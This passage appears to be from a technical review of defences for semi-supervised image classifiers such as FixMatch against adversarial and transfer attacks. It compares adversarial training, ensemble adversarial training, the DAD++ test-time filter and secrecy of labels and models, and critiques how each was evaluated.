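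Adversarial training looks like a much worse trade-off for FixMatch on CIFAR-100. Undefended FixMatch, trained with 10,000 labels, had 77.25% accuracy on clean images and 44.36% under GAAS. SRST-AWR had only 54.25% on clean images. Even if transferred examples did not reduce its accuracy, SRST-AWR would have higher overall accuracy than FixMatch only if more than 70% of incoming images were adversarial. This comparison is too pessimistic about the defense, because SRST-AWR had only 4,000 labels and a better transfer attack would reduce FixMatch's accuracy further. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure if a single misclassified image could be disastrous. But a trainer who expects occasional attacks of this strength might reasonably decide against adversarial training.

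An attacker who has the shared labels and similar unlabeled images can also train the substitute with SRST-AWR. This substitute's gradients would probably align better with the defended target's than an ordinary network's would, but no published experiment seems to have tested this.

### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Adversarial training can produce a classifier that looks robust but fails against transferred examples. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, describe how this happens with a fast inner attack such as FGSM. Training can lower the loss by making the classifier resistant or by changing the gradients until FGSM finds only weak perturbations. In the second case, the classifier remains vulnerable to simple black-box attacks.

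In ensemble adversarial training, the trainer first trains several other networks and keeps them fixed, then adds adversarial examples made using them to the classifier's training data. The classifier can't weaken these examples by changing its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them correctly.

This suits semi-supervised classifiers well, because the trainer has the same labeled images as the GAAS attacker and can build the attacker's substitutes in advance. For example, the trainer could train a few Wide ResNets, a ResNet50 and a ViT on the shared labels, then use all of them to craft adversarial examples from the unlabeled images. The crafting would have to use pseudo-labels, with the same risk of pushing an image toward its true class.

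Nobody seems to have tried this defence on a semi-supervised classifier. A proper test would include white-box attacks, and also transfer attacks whose substitutes and crafting methods were not used in training, because a classifier can learn to resist examples crafted on a fixed set of networks and still be fooled by examples from others.

### Correcting images at test time

DAD++, by Nayak and colleagues, protects a trained classifier without needing labels, training data or retraining. A detector estimates the probability that an incoming image is clean, and a filter then removes some of the image's fine detail, where adversarial perturbations are often strongest.

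The filter uses a Fourier transform to separate the image's smooth, low-frequency patterns from its fine, high-frequency ones, then keeps only the frequencies below a cutoff r. A lower cutoff removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. DAD++ raises the cutoff in steps of two, comparing the filtered image's similarity to the original with how often the classifier's original prediction is unchanged. It stops when keeping more detail seems to let the perturbation dominate. The minimum cutoff is the image width multiplied by the detector's probability that the image is clean. For an image 32 pixels wide, a probability of 0.9 gives a minimum of about 28, so the filter changes almost nothing, while a probability of 0.1 gives a minimum of about 3.

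Nayak and colleagues tested the defense on FixMatch and FlexMatch classifiers that had no accuracy left under either attack. These are the CIFAR-10 results with a detector first trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing:

| Classifier | Attack | Clean accuracy without and with DAD++ | Adversarial accuracy with DAD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | PGD | 92.69% → 91.45% | 29.58% |
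| FixMatch | AutoAttack | 92.69% → 89.17% | 37.55% |
| FlexMatch | PGD | 94.80% → 91.85% | 35.26% |
| FlexMatch | AutoAttack | 94.80% → 91.24% | 41.02% |

The defense lowers clean accuracy by one to four points here, far less than adversarial training usually does. With a detector first trained on handwritten digits, FlexMatch lost only 0.13 points of clean accuracy in the AutoAttack test, but its adversarial accuracy was 32.67%. On SVHN, FixMatch's best adversarial accuracy was 52.52% under PGD and 71.19% under AutoAttack, and it lost less than 0.3 points on clean images.

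I wouldn't rely on these gains, because the attacks weren't adapted to the defense. Nayak and colleagues made the adversarial examples on the bare classifier and then passed them through the defense. That would explain why accuracy is higher under AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, since neither attack was designed to get past the filter. An attacker who knew about DAD++ could keep the perturbation in the low frequencies or include the filter in the gradient calculation. The detector also had an unusual advantage because it adapted to the test set's own mixture of clean and adversarial images, though without labels for which were adversarial. A real defender would first have to collect a batch of the attacker's images.

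Nayak and colleagues did not test DAD++ on transferred examples. They tested it on adversarial images that had already fooled the classifier, where a filter that changes the answer has a good chance of correcting it. But many transferred examples fail, and FixMatch still classified 44% of the GAAS images correctly. If the detector flags those images as adversarial, the filter may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the worst case, it would make all of those answers wrong. Even if it also corrected 38% of the images that had fooled FixMatch, as in the best CIFAR-10 result, accuracy would fall from 44% to about 21%. The real effect is probably milder, but DAD++ needs to be tested on failed transfer attacks before anyone uses it to defend against transfer attacks.

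### Keeping labels and models secret

Secrecy can force the attacker to use a worse substitute, though it doesn't make the classifier itself more robust. Jo, Kim and Suh suggest that trainers use private models with their own settings, random seeds or architectures. In their private-model test, the attack reduced accuracy by 6% to 35%, far less than the largest drops in their main experiment. This is the only defense here that researchers tested with transferred examples on a semi-supervised target.

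The attacker in that test used one substitute at a time. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can craft examples on several different networks at once, as Dong and colleagues did, so the test probably overstates the protection. Keeping only the random seed private gives very little protection, since Abdelkader and colleagues' examples transferred well between ResNet18s trained from different seeds.

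Keeping the labeled images private would stop an attacker from training a substitute model on exactly the same labels. But the attacker can label other images of the same classes, which might work nearly as well. Keeping the images private also costs more than using a public dataset, because the trainer has to pay someone to label new ones.

Keeping the labels private also does little to stop an attacker who can query the classifier, because the attacker can use its outputs as new labels. Limiting each customer's queries would be more useful, since SemiAdv did much worse with 100 queries than with 1,600. However, an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.
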